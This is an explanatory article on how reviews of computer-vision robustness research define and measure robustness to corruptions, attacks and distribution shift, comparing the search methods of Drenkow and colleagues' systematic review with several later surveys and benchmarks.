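# Reviews of robustness research in computer vision: what is measured and what is neglected

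## What do "robustness" and "systematic review" mean here?

In computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, robustness is the extent to which a model keeps its performance when its input images change in ways that leave the right answer the same. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign when it is dark, grainy or slightly out of focus. Researchers have tested image-recognition systems on such changes for more than a decade, and several reviews have examined which tasks and image changes this work covers, how it scores them, and what it leaves out. Understanding those reviews requires terms from machine learning and from medicine, where many of the methods for reviewing research were developed.

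### Training, testing and what a test score covers

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Today it is nearly always a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable values. During training, an optimisation procedure gradually changes these values using labelled images, so that the network's answers move closer to the labels. The developers use a separate batch of images, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and a third batch, the test set, only to measure the final version.

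Researchers keep the training, validation and test batches apart because a network can memorise its training images. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) generated all their images from 14 photographed signs, so they split the photographs first, with ten for training, two for validation and two for testing. They kept every mirror image in the same batch as its original. If they had shuffled the finished images instead, near-copies of the test images would have ended up in the training batch.

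A model's clean accuracy is the share of correct answers it gives on the original, unaltered test images, and it can be very high. Maletzky and colleagues report that the best result on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of small photographs in 43 classes, was 99.66% when they wrote.

A score like that estimates how well the network will do on more images of the same sort. Each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the collection, so rare conditions have little effect on the score. If snow hid part of one test sign in every 500, a network could misread every snowy sign and still reach 99.66%, because snowy signs would make up 0.2% of the test and a network with that score misreads 0.34%. If the collection holds no snowy signs, the score doesn't measure how well the network reads them.

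Experiments on altered images confirm this. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested baseline methods on traffic signs under controlled difficult conditions. Every method's performance dropped severely, and adding the difficult conditions to the training data did not necessarily help. The problem has persisted through several generations of networks. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which collected over a million sign images from around the world, still warns that high benchmark accuracy does not necessarily carry over to real driving, and lists blurred, occluded and degraded signs among the open challenges. The robustness gap is the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on altered ones. A robustness tactic is a deliberate change to data, architecture or training meant to narrow that gap.

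### Snow, a sticker and a border crossing

Images change for largely unrelated reasons. Suppose a car reads speed limits using a camera and a classifier trained on German signs.

A corruption is a change to an image that arises without an attacker, such as snow settling on the lens and covering part of a sign. Other examples are noise, blur, fog and compression. The term covers simulated versions as well as natural ones.

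Now suppose that someone obtains the classifier, or a good copy of it, and computes a pattern of coloured patches that makes it classify a 30 sign as an 80 sign. They print the pattern on a sticker and put it on the sign. A driver still sees a 30 sign, with a sticker on it. The pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a change optimised to make a model fail. Maletzky and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on sign classifiers that use perturbations people cannot see.

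Then the car drives into Austria. The lens is clean and there is no attacker, but the pictograms on the signs differ slightly from the German ones. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training images and the test images. Maletzky and colleagues trained 108 networks on current Austrian, proposed Austrian or German pictograms and found that they generalised poorly to a design they had not been trained on. The images were synthetic and had been degraded to bring out small differences between the designs, so the result shows a weakness but does not give an error rate for real border crossings.

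Reviews disagree on whether corruptions are a kind of distribution shift. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classes them as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the input images. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) treats snow as a rare draw from an unchanged distribution and keeps "shift" for a real change of conditions, such as a new country. The choice depends largely on whether the original distribution is taken to include winter conditions. The same test on snowy images may therefore appear under either term, and a literature search that uses only one could miss relevant papers.

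Attackers and weather also call for different arithmetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the distribution that supplies both, and $C$ for a set of corruptions $c$. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

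the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. It is the accuracy that remains under the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker can find, provided that the size of $\delta$ stays below a small budget $b$. A model can do well on the average and very badly in the worst case.

The usual measure of size is the $L_p$ norm. If $\delta_i$ is the amount by which pixel $i$ changes, then

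$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=2$, the $L_p$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any single pixel. In a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a faint haze that adds 0.01 to every pixel has an $L_2$ norm of 0.64 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.01. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each by 0.5 has norms of 5 and 0.5. The sticker is much larger by both measures, even though it leaves almost 98% of the image unchanged. Some researchers instead count the changed pixels and call this $L_0$, although strictly it is not a norm. The sticker is then the smaller change, at 100 pixels against 4,096. An $L_p$ bound therefore sets an exact limit on the numerical size of a change, but that size is only loosely related to what a person would notice.

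A perturbation budget does at least give attack research a formal definition of robustness. Drenkow and colleagues point out that work on natural image changes has mostly lacked one. Fog, for example, has no obvious budget, so researchers have to decide which corruptions to include and how strong to make them.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

The best-known example of such decisions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, and wrote programs that imitate 15 corruptions in four groups. Each corruption comes at five strengths, or severities, so each photograph has 75 altered versions.

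| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light); shot noise (from the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (as from bit errors) | Speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the pixel is brighter |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (the camera moves quickly); zoom (the camera moves towards the object) | Gaussian blur |
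| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on a lens or window); fog; brightness (as daylight varies) | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic stretching of small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression | Saturation (colours stronger or weaker) |

Snow on the car's lens has no exact counterpart in the table, but is somewhere between snow, frost and spatter. The grouping is also a little arbitrary. Wang and colleagues, for example, list brightness under digital changes.

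Where possible, the corruptions vary randomly within a severity level, so each foggy image, for example, has its own fog cloud. The severity levels range from barely noticeable changes to ones that ruin the image. All the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian-noise set also has slight compression corruption.

Researchers using the benchmark may train on ImageNet and other data. They may also use ordinary augmentation (altered copies of training images), such as cropping and mirroring, or distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and want anyone who does to say so clearly. They argue that a network fitted to these corruptions would look more robust than it is, and cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. The four extra corruptions,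 which include speckle noise and spatter, let developers tune a model without using the test corruptions.

Evaluation begins with a network's error on clean images, which was 43.5% for AlexNet (2012) and 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. These figures are needed to separate the errors caused by fog, for example, from those the network would have made in clear weather. The standard summary score, the mean corruption error, is a model's error on the corrupted images relative to AlexNet's.

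### What a review can establish

ImageNet-C comes from a benchmark study, which ran specific models on specific images under one protocol and reported the results. Such a study can show how accurate ResNet-50 is in simulated fog, but not how many other researchers test fog or how they simulate it. Answering those questions requires a review of the literature, and the review's method limits the conclusions it can support.

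*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. In practice, the reviewers fix their search and selection criteria in advance and report both. A reader can then rely on a count such as "40 of 200 studies tested fog", within the limits of the databases, search terms and closing date. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers can also estimate, for example, how much a given technique improves accuracy in fog, and judge how far to trust that estimate.

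A scoping review uses the same kind of structured search for a broader purpose, mapping the concepts and methods of a literature without pooling its results. In *Systematic review or scoping review?*, Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) recommend it for clarifying definitions, finding gaps and examining how a field conducts its research. They cite a scoping review of studies that measured wear in a type of hip replacement, where the methods varied so much that the reviewers called for standard measurements. Scoping reviewers do not usually assess the included studies for risk of bias, meaning design flaws that push results in one direction, so their work supports only limited advice for practice. By these criteria, most questions about robustness research as a whole, such as how authors define robustness, which datasets they test it on and how they measure it, are scoping questions, whatever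 the review is called. Drenkow and colleagues ask mostly questions of this kind.

In a traditional or narrative survey, authors choose the work they consider important rather than following a fixed search. Munn and colleagues regard the result as subjective because it relies heavily on what the authors already know. A good narrative survey may be the quickest way into a subject, but if it doesn't mention fog, readers can't tell whether the field has neglected fog or the authors left that work out. Some publications combine types. Wang and colleagues, for example, survey methods and also run their own benchmark of pretrained networks, so claims in the two parts rest on different evidence.

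### PRISMA

PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the standard for writing up systematic reviews. (A meta-analysis statistically combines the numerical results of several studies.) PRISMA dates from 2009, and its most recent update as of 2026 is PRISMA 2020 (Roever, Page and Moher, 2026, *PRISMA 2020*).

Its core is a checklist of 27 items. Authors state their question and their criteria for including studies. They list every database with the date of the last search, give the full search text, and report how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. They then show how they narrowed the records found to the studies included, ideally in a flow diagram, and explain why they excluded studies that looked eligible, naming each one. Other items cover risk of bias, the certainty of the evidence, registration of the review and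 access to its data.

Page and colleagues also distinguish a study from the reports that describe it. This distinction is useful in machine learning, where the same experiments often appear first as a preprint and later as a conference paper, and a careless reviewer might count them twice. The standard is meant mainly for reviews of health interventions. Many of its items apply elsewhere, but a reviewer of robustness papers has to work out what "risk of bias" means when the subjects are networks and test images. For scoping reviews, Tricco, Lillie and colleagues (2018) published a separate extension, *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)*, with 20 essential items and two optional ones. It drops, among other things, the item on risk of bias across studies.

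PRISMA covers only how a review is reported. Page and colleagues state that it is not a guide to conducting a review and should not be used to grade one. A review can comply fully with the checklist and still have a poor search. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 200 systematic reviews that cite PRISMA. Of these, 55.5% described using it for something outside its scope, typically as a guide to conduct, and only 20.5% clearly used it for reporting. The remaining 24% were ambiguous, often because they said only that they had "followed" PRISMA. Since 88% of the sample came from biomedical journals, the rates may differ for computer-science reviews.

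## Which reviews exist, and how did they choose what to read?

The review by Drenkow and colleagues comes closest to the PRISMA model among general reviews of robustness in computer vision. They posted it in 2021, revised it in 2022, and wrote that nobody had yet published a systematic review of robustness to natural image changes. Most later reviews are narrative surveys or cover a wider subject, so claims about how common a practice is in the field still depend heavily on Drenkow and colleagues' search, which ended in July 2021.

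### The 2021 search, step by step

Drenkow and colleagues asked four questions: how researchers formally define robustness; which datasets they test it on, and how they collect or synthesise the altered images; how they score it on ordinary vision tasks; and which robustness tactics they propose.

To answer them, they searched one database, Compendex, an index of engineering literature with over 27 million records, for papers from January 2012 to July 2021. For their broad query, a paper needed a word beginning with "robust" in any field of its record, a subject heading for computer vision, and another for deep learning or some kind of neural network. The database assigns these headings from a controlled vocabulary, so a paper that only uses the term "machine vision" can still turn up if its indexer filed it under computer vision.

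Many robustness papers present a general method and use images only to test it, so their titles and abstracts may not mention vision. The reviewers therefore ran a second query that dropped the computer-vision condition but accepted only papers from 17 named venues, including the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. They then removed duplicates, discarded papers whose titles and abstracts were clearly irrelevant, and read the rest in full.

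To be included, a paper had to apply deep learning to two-dimensional images and either propose a robustness tactic or evaluate a model on altered images, or both. It also had to concern the images given to a trained model, which ruled out papers about wrong labels in the training data. The reviewers excluded papers on attacks unless they also tested natural changes. They also excluded papers only about cleaning up images, for example by removing noise, and papers without quantitative results, such as other surveys.

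The review's appendix gives a more confusing version of these rules, in which a study was ineligible if it met *all* six exclusion criteria. Hardly any paper could do that, since one criterion describes work on text or audio and another describes methods for restoring images. Reading "all" as "any" doesn't work either, because one criterion is the lack of a robustness tactic, and nine included studies have none. The intention is fairly clear from the main text, but anyone repeating the selection would have to decide some cases for themselves.

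For each paper that passed, the reviewers filled in a template covering the task, the kind of images, the corruptions, the metrics, the tactic, and whether the training corruptions matched the test corruptions.

They kept 53 studies, the earliest from 2013, but their breakdowns include only 52. In the text, 31 studies aim explicitly at robustness and offer a tactic for it, 12 propose more general methods and show robustness only in their evaluations, and 9 only evaluate. The table that sorts the papers by tactic splits them into 32, 11 and 9. The missing study is probably one from 2020 on visual saliency (which parts of an image attract attention) by Sun, Prabhushankar and AlRegib. It appears in the review's lists of tasks and corruptions but not in its list of tactics. The error doesn't change the general picture, but the counts are only accurate to within a paper or two.

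Drenkow and colleagues write that they developed their protocol according to PRISMA, but they do not mention some items on its checklist, including registration of the protocol, how many people screened each paper, and any appraisal of the studies' quality. The lack of an appraisal matters little for counts, such as how many papers test fog, since a badly designed fog experiment is still included. It matters more for statements about how well the tactics work.

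### Surveys that rely on the authors' judgement

The survey by Wang and colleagues first appeared in 2023, and its current version covers work from 2012 to 2024. They call their overview systematic, which fairly describes how they sort methods into data augmentation, learning strategies and network components, but they don't say how they found or selected papers. The one search they report, of the Web of Science database for phrases such as "image corruption" and "corruption robustness", produced only a chart of publications and citations per year.

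The survey defines its scope as methods that researchers evaluate in the way Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed. This keeps the methods roughly comparable, but the survey can't show how much of the field follows that procedure. The published scores were still too inconsistent to compare directly, so the survey includes its own benchmark.

The lack of a selection protocol makes it hard to explain why the two reviews seem to disagree. Drenkow and colleagues found tactics spread fairly evenly over data, architecture and optimisation (changes to the training objective). Wang and colleagues conclude that most research goes into data augmentation, and 34 of the 59 methods in their overview table come under that heading. The field may have changed after 2021, or Wang and colleagues may have known more papers on augmentation. Part of the difference also comes from how the reviews classify methods.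 Both include a 2020 method that trains a network on deliberately difficult images, generated under a maximum-entropy rule, but Drenkow and colleagues file it under optimisation and Wang and colleagues file it under data augmentation. Finding out how much of the disagreement is real would require a documented search with one set of categories.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) covers more recent work. Visual foundation models are networks that developers pretrain on very large image collections and then reuse for many tasks. For example, CLIP learns to match images with text, SAM marks out the objects in a picture, and LLaVA combines an image encoder like CLIP's with a language model to answer questions about images. Of the eight recent models listed in the paper's overview, six date from 2022 or later, after the 2021 search had closed.

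The outline of their article has no section on how they found or chose papers, although their five research questions might suggest a systematic review. They also use "robustness" more broadly, to cover distribution shifts, noisy or distorted images and attacks, and they simulate all of these on four families of networks. Their review is a useful guide to the newer models and the defences people have tried, but not to how often researchers test any particular condition. The same is largely true of *A comprehensive survey of robust deep learning in computer vision* (Liu and Jin, 2023), which gives an overview of robustness in general but focuses mostly on adversarial examples.

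### Two wider searches

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wang and colleagues above, report more about what they read. They review ways to assess the robustness of image classifiers against both attacks and corruptions. They searched more than 3,000 documents from 1975 to 2023 and analysed over 400, including 30 reviews and 15 technical standards. Their introduction gives these totals but doesn't name the databases or the selection criteria, so readers can't repeat the search. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the work, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2026), on 9 June 2026. This makes it the most recent review here by publication date, though the search described in the preprint ended in 2023.

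The standards are a useful addition because Drenkow and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed research. Wang, Ai and colleagues quote a 2022 draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines robustness as how well an AI system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". The draft treats robustness as a component of reliability, while two other ISO/IEC documents treat reliability as a component of robustness. A German specification from 2020, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates robustness to attacks from robustness to corrupted data, and places corruption under dataset shift. The reviews disagree about a similar question, whether snow is a distribution shift.

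Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, documented a much larger search, but it covered all of AI. They combined two words for robustness, three for AI and 26 for context (such as "reliability", "noise" and "explainability") into 156 queries. In July 2022 they ran these queries in Google Scholar, Scopus, Semantic Scholar and the Web of Science, and collected about 100,000 records. Removing duplicates left 45,400, and removing papers from outside the period they covered left 35,800. They screened the abstracts by hand and kept 1,800. After further filtering, they analysed 560 papers, of which they discuss about 370. They also published the lists of papers, so others can check individual decisions.

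Unlike Drenkow and colleagues, they included some preprints. Those that had not passed peer review needed at least 50 citations if they dated from 2019 or earlier, and at least 15 if they were newer. These preprints make up 4% of the selection. The rule brings in influential preprints quickly, but it favours popular subjects, because papers on them collect citations sooner.

The way this survey selected papers limits its use for finding gaps in vision research. Its context words include "adversarial" but not "corruption", "blur" or "weather", so a paper on fog could be included only by matching a more general word like "performance". The reviewers also excluded papers that require specialist knowledge of a field such as healthcare. In the last filtering step, they labelled each paper by topic and dropped those whose labels, such as "event detection", occurred only once. This is a reasonable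 way to get a manageable set of themes, but it removes the rare topics that someone studying neglect would want to find.

| Review | Literature covered | Selection | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drenkow and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) | January 2012 to July 2021 | One database, two queries, stated criteria; 53 studies | Natural image changes in deep learning for vision |
| Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) | 2012 to 2024 | Authors' choice, with no search procedure | Methods against common corruptions, plus new experiments |
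| Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024, in a journal 2026) | 1975 to 2023 | Over 3,000 documents searched, over 400 analysed | Ways to assess image classifiers under corruptions and attacks |
| Tocchetti and colleagues (2025) | January 2012 to July 2022 | Four databases, 156 queries; 560 papers analysed | Robustness in all of AI |
| Gupta and Passerone (2025) | Models up to 2025 | Five questions, no section on selection | Shifts, distortions and attacks on visual foundation models |

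### How much the 2021 review could have missed

Nobody seems to have published an update of the 2021 search, so its limits still matter. Drenkow and colleagues concede that their search restrictions make it more likely that they excluded relevant papers, but say the terms and venues were broad enough to prevent this. However, they seem to have excluded at least one relevant paper, a large study of the robustness of convolutional networks by Djolonga and colleagues. It appeared in June 2021 at CVPR, one of the 17 venues, yet it is not among the 53 papers, and the reviewers cite it as a separate effort. Compendex may not have indexed the proceedings by July, in which case the review covers the last few months of its search period less fully than it appears to.

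The figures from Tocchetti and colleagues only partly show whether searching more databases would have helped. More than half of their 100,000 records were duplicates, but some of these came from overlapping queries rather than overlapping databases. The totals don't show how many papers a search of one database would have missed.

The effect of excluding preprints is easier to trace. In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues posted a benchmark for object detectors in bad weather. Drenkow and colleagues cite it but do not count it, presumably because it was a preprint. Only four of their 53 studies deal with object detection, so adding this one would raise that count by a quarter. Counts this small are weak evidence for ranking one task above another.

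The large differences are much more reliable. Image classification accounts for 38 of the 53 studies, and its share would fall below half only if the reviewers had missed at least 24 more studies of other tasks than of classification. So the finding that classification dominated the peer-reviewed literature up to mid-2021 is well supported. It is less certain that classification still dominates. *EasyRobust* (2025), which introduces a software toolkit for robust image classification, describes robustness in detection, segmentation and image retrieval as still not thoroughly studied. But that passage treats 2023 conference papers as the newest work, so it is probably out of date as evidence about 2025.

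Leaving out papers on attacks does limited damage, because a paper that tests a network only against attacks gives no direct evidence of how it copes with natural changes such as fog, and Drenkow and colleagues did include papers that tested both. They acknowledge that they may have excluded methods that would also work on natural changes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues cite work that supports this concern, in which training on adversarial noise also made networks more robust to common corruptions. The review's list of tactics is therefore likely to be less complete than its account of what researchers had tested.

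Drenkow and colleagues' finding that the field mostly lacks a formal definition of robustness also holds, since a few missed papers would hardly change it. The standards do define robustness, but a phrase like "under any circumstances" doesn't specify which image changes count, how strong they may be, or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

The query also required every paper to contain a word beginning with "robust". It may therefore miss researchers who study the same problem under the name "domain generalisation" (training on one kind of data so that a model works on others). Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues regard corruption robustness as part of domain generalisation. A group of researchers with its own vocabulary is also likely to have its own datasets, so the review's account of which datasets people use may be less representative than its account of, say, the most common tasks.

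### Models from after the cut-off

The most serious limit is that the search ended when vision-language models, which take images and text together, were just appearing. CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA from 2023. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, has no counterpart among the 53 studies. Its benchmark, BENCH-C, takes questions from six existing collections and includes many about charts, maps, web pages and text in images, because the answers depend on fine detail that a corruption can destroy. The questions were also deliberately selected to favour examples that respond to corruption. The benchmark is therefore good at exposing failures, but its failure rates don't estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary questions.

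Adding such papers to the 2021 review would take more than a new search. The reviewers' template has an item for whether the training corruptions match the test corruptions. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a reviewer can usually tell from the description of the training. CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of internet images, and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues warn that these may include the test images themselves or the same kinds of corruption. A good score could then reflect earlier exposure to the test conditions, and a reviewer could not complete that item without access to the training data.

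## Which tasks and image changes does the literature test?

Drenkow and colleagues sort image changes by where they arise between the scene and the finished image file. Fog, camera noise and heavy compression, for example, can each make a road sign unreadable, but they arise at different points. They base this sorting on a causal model of how a labelled image is produced, which Drenkow and colleagues set out because they found no suitable alternative in the papers they reviewed.

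### One road scene in the causal model

A causal model consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's value depends on the variables that point to it and on some random variation.

Suppose a car's camera photographs a speed-limit sign at dusk. The task, $T$, is to name the limit. It separates the concepts of interest, $C$, in this case speed-limit signs, from the environment, $E$. The environment has two parts: appearance, $E_A$, which includes the weather and the light, and distractors, $E_D$, such as a lorry or a branch in front of the sign. The sensor, $S$, records the scene. A rendering step, $R$, may then process the recording, and the result is the image, $X$. The label, $Y$, depends on the image and the task together, so the same photograph could have the label "30" for one task and "lorry" for another. For the later steps, the model has the equations

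$$S=\psi(C,E_D,\varepsilon_S),\quad R=\rho(S,\varepsilon_R),\quad X=\lambda(R,\varepsilon_X),\quad Y=\kappa(T,X,\varepsilon_Y),$$

where each $\varepsilon$ stands for random variation.

Fog acts at $E_A$, where it makes the sign and the lorry paler before light reaches the lens. Noise arises at $S$, because in dim light the sensor collects few photons and the random variation in their number shows up as grain. JPEG compression happens at $R$, when the car's computer discards fine detail to save space. A change at one step affects the later steps but not the earlier ones.

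One cause can also produce several corruptions. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera in low light. The camera can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, or open the aperture wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus. It can also raise its sensitivity, which adds noise. Often no setting avoids all three effects, and a single photograph may show all of them.

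*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same model and adds a fourth source, the transfer of data within the system, for faults such as a damaged cable or a memory error. It also records the appearance of a change separately from its cause. Blur, for example, can come from a badly focused lens, from movement or from software that smooths the image, and a network that copes with one kind may fail on another. Assigning a single cause sometimes requires judgement. Contrast is a "digital" corruption in ImageNet-C, but Drenkow and colleagues list it under the sensor, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to image processing.

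### Is snow a corruption in a country that rarely has it?

Ordinary road photographs include little fog, so a tester who wants to study fog has to make it more common. In a causal model this is an intervention, which replaces the rule that sets one variable and leaves earlier variables unchanged. The simplest kind fixes the variable at one value. A soft intervention draws the value from a distribution that the tester chooses. If 1% of journeys are foggy, the tester might draw fog half the time and check every type of sign in fog.

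Intervening is different from selecting existing photographs. A tester who selects all photographs of snow-warning signs will also get more mountain roads and snow, because those signs stand where it snows. If the tester instead intervenes to make the sign a snow warning, the weather stays the same.

Drenkow and colleagues regard simulated corruptions as interventions of this kind. Strictly, a program that adds fog to a finished photograph changes $X$ and only imitates a change to $E_A$, because the camera could not respond to the fog.

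They then formally define corruptions as rare draws. Weather $e$ counts as a corruption if $p(E_A=e)<\delta$ for some small threshold $\delta$, and similar conditions apply to the sensor and to rendering. The test makes rare weather common but doesn't change the distribution that describes real roads.

They give snow in Egypt as an example of a condition that stays rare. For a car built for Egyptian roads, a snow-covered sign is a corruption. If the same car goes to Norway, it undergoes a distribution shift, and snow is common enough there that it may no longer count as a corruption. Photographs of snow-covered signs from the two countries could be identical pixel for pixel. The distinction is consistent, but researchers must specify which roads and years the distribution covers before they can classify an image as corrupted.

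It is harder to choose a term for snowy test images when the place has no recorded snow. Drenkow and colleagues write that if the assumed distribution gives corrupted images a probability of zero, a test set of such images is a distribution shift. The choice of term then depends on whether the probability is zero or just very small. Data can't settle this, so the tester has to assume an answer. Even if 10,000 independent photographs contain no snow, the true share could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the 95% confidence level).

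This also explains much of the disagreement with Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, who class corruptions as distribution shift. Their formal definition excludes the test corruptions from the classifier's training distribution. These corruptions therefore have zero probability in that distribution, so they are also a distribution shift by Drenkow and colleagues' rule.

Common corruptions fit the rarity definition less well than snow does. Low-light noise and mild compression are not rare for most cameras, because night falls every day and cameras routinely save photographs as JPEGs. A condition's rarity in the training images probably affects a network's performance more. *OODFace* (2024), which tested 19 face-recognition models, is consistent with this. Every type of corruption reduced performance, but colour shifts and defocus blur had almost no effect on most models, possibly because collections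 of face photographs already contain some of both.

The distinction between corruption and shift is therefore useful for stating assumptions. It is much less useful for sorting published experiments because, as Drenkow and colleagues note, the studies they reviewed rarely examine how likely their corruptions are.

### Tasks: mostly classification, at least until 2021

Of the 53 studies that Drenkow and colleagues included, published up to July 2021, 38 tested image classification. Four tested object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it, and two tested segmentation, in which it labels every pixel. Two covered optical flow (the motion of each point between video frames) and two covered saliency. One study each covered texture classification, matching small image patches, features from multi-spectral images, and visual odometry, which estimates a camera's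 movement from its images.

A car has to find a sign before it can read it, so testing classification alone covers only part of the task. The results also may not carry over to the other parts. One reason, given in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), is that segmentation networks differ systematically from classifiers in architecture and training objective.

Some corruptions also test something different when they are applied to detection instead of classification. ImageNet-C's elastic stretching leaves a dog's class label correct, but in detection it can move the dog while the labelled box stays where it was. Becker and colleagues warn that part of the measured loss then comes from misplaced labels rather than from the network.

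Nobody seems to have published a later count by task for the whole field. In May 2025, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* still described this kind of research as predominantly about classification, and its authors knew of no large-scale robustness study of segmentation or detection. They ran 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, using both corruptions and attacks. They found that performance on clean images had improved over the years, but robustness had not improved as much.

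Other recent work covers more unusual tasks. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) applied the 15 standard corruptions to five datasets for open-vocabulary segmentation, where categories are not limited to a fixed list. *VisMoDAl* (2025) examined vision-language models on tasks such as captioning corrupted images. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested four models that detect camouflaged objects, using eight corruptions at five severities. The best model kept 92.3% of its performance on clean images.

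Researchers have moved into tasks that had almost no robustness papers in 2021, but classification's share of the literature may not have fallen. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues report that publications on corruption robustness were still increasing in 2023, and the number of classification papers may have grown as fast as the number on those other tasks.

### Sources of change: the sensor comes first

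Drenkow and colleagues also counted studies by the source of the image changes. They report 25 studies of sensor changes, 9 of environmental changes, 7 of rendering changes and 13 that combined all three. The categories overlap, so some of the 25 sensor studies also covered other changes.

| Source of the change | Examples | Studies listed | Listed under this source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Noise, defocus and motion blur, lens distortion | 25 | 17 |
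| Environment | Rain, snow, fog, dusk, glare, occlusion | 9 | 5 |
| Rendering | Compression, filters, conversion to line drawings | 7 | 3 |
| All three | ImageNet-C and similar collections | 14 (13 in the text) | 14 |

Eight studies appear under both the sensor and one other source. The table lists 47 distinct works, so it omits some of the 53 studies. Of the works listed, 39 tested at least one sensor change, 23 an environmental change and 21 a rendering change. Sensor changes are still the most common, but their lead is much smaller than in the figures of 25, 9 and 7.

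However, 12 of the 14 works in the last row used a common benchmark such as ImageNet-C, so much of the environmental testing relies on the same few weather simulations. Convenience is a likely reason for the focus on sensors. Adding Gaussian noise to an image takes one line of code, but realistic rain requires a model of the scene or photographs taken in the rain.

There is no later count by source either, but newer benchmarks give some indication. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues list three weather effects among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. One of its successors, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, has ten new corruptions that look as different as possible from the old ones, none of which is weather. Another, ImageNet-3DCC, accounts for scene depth, but only one of its 12 corruptions, fog, is weather.

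Becker and colleagues' detection benchmark simulates 16 corruptions, including camera and system failures such as damaged focus motors, faulty white balance and memory errors. Some of these cause abrupt failures unlike anything in the older sets. Only fog comes from the environment. The range of corruptions tested has widened since 2021, but few of the additions involve weather.

### Which changes do the most damage?

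Thirty-one of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed compared several categories of corruption. Noise reduced performance the most in 20 of them, and blur did in 5. In 11 studies, accuracy under noise was more than 20% below clean accuracy even with the study's own robustness tactic, and in 6 of those the loss was over 30%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the reviewers elsewhere describe a fall from 76.1% to 50.4% as a gap of 25.7%.

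Noise remains a problem for at least some later models. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, examined 19 corruptions. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise, at severity 4, consistently lowered accuracy across the networks it used.

These results don't show that networks are inherently more sensitive to noise than to blur, because the two may not be equally strong at the same severity level. Becker and colleagues measured this using the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

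$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $\mathrm{MAX}$ is the largest possible pixel value and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the average squared change per pixel. A lower value means a stronger change. At severity 3, Gaussian noise had a PSNR of 15.8 decibels and defocus blur 22.2, so the noise had altered the pixels roughly four times as much in terms of squared change. Part of the apparent weakness to noise may simply reflect stronger noise.

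Strength can't be the whole explanation, since fog at severity 3 was stronger still, at 12.3 decibels. Fog mostly shifts large areas together, while noise changes neighbouring pixels independently. Noise is the strongest of the three on LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a trained network (0.51, against 0.43 for defocus and 0.31 for fog). But because LPIPS relies on a network, it is not an independent measure of what is difficult for networks. Becker and colleagues also used photographs from COCO, a detection dataset, and many of the older studies set their own noise levels. The safest conclusion is that noise usually does the most damage at the strengths researchers choose to test.

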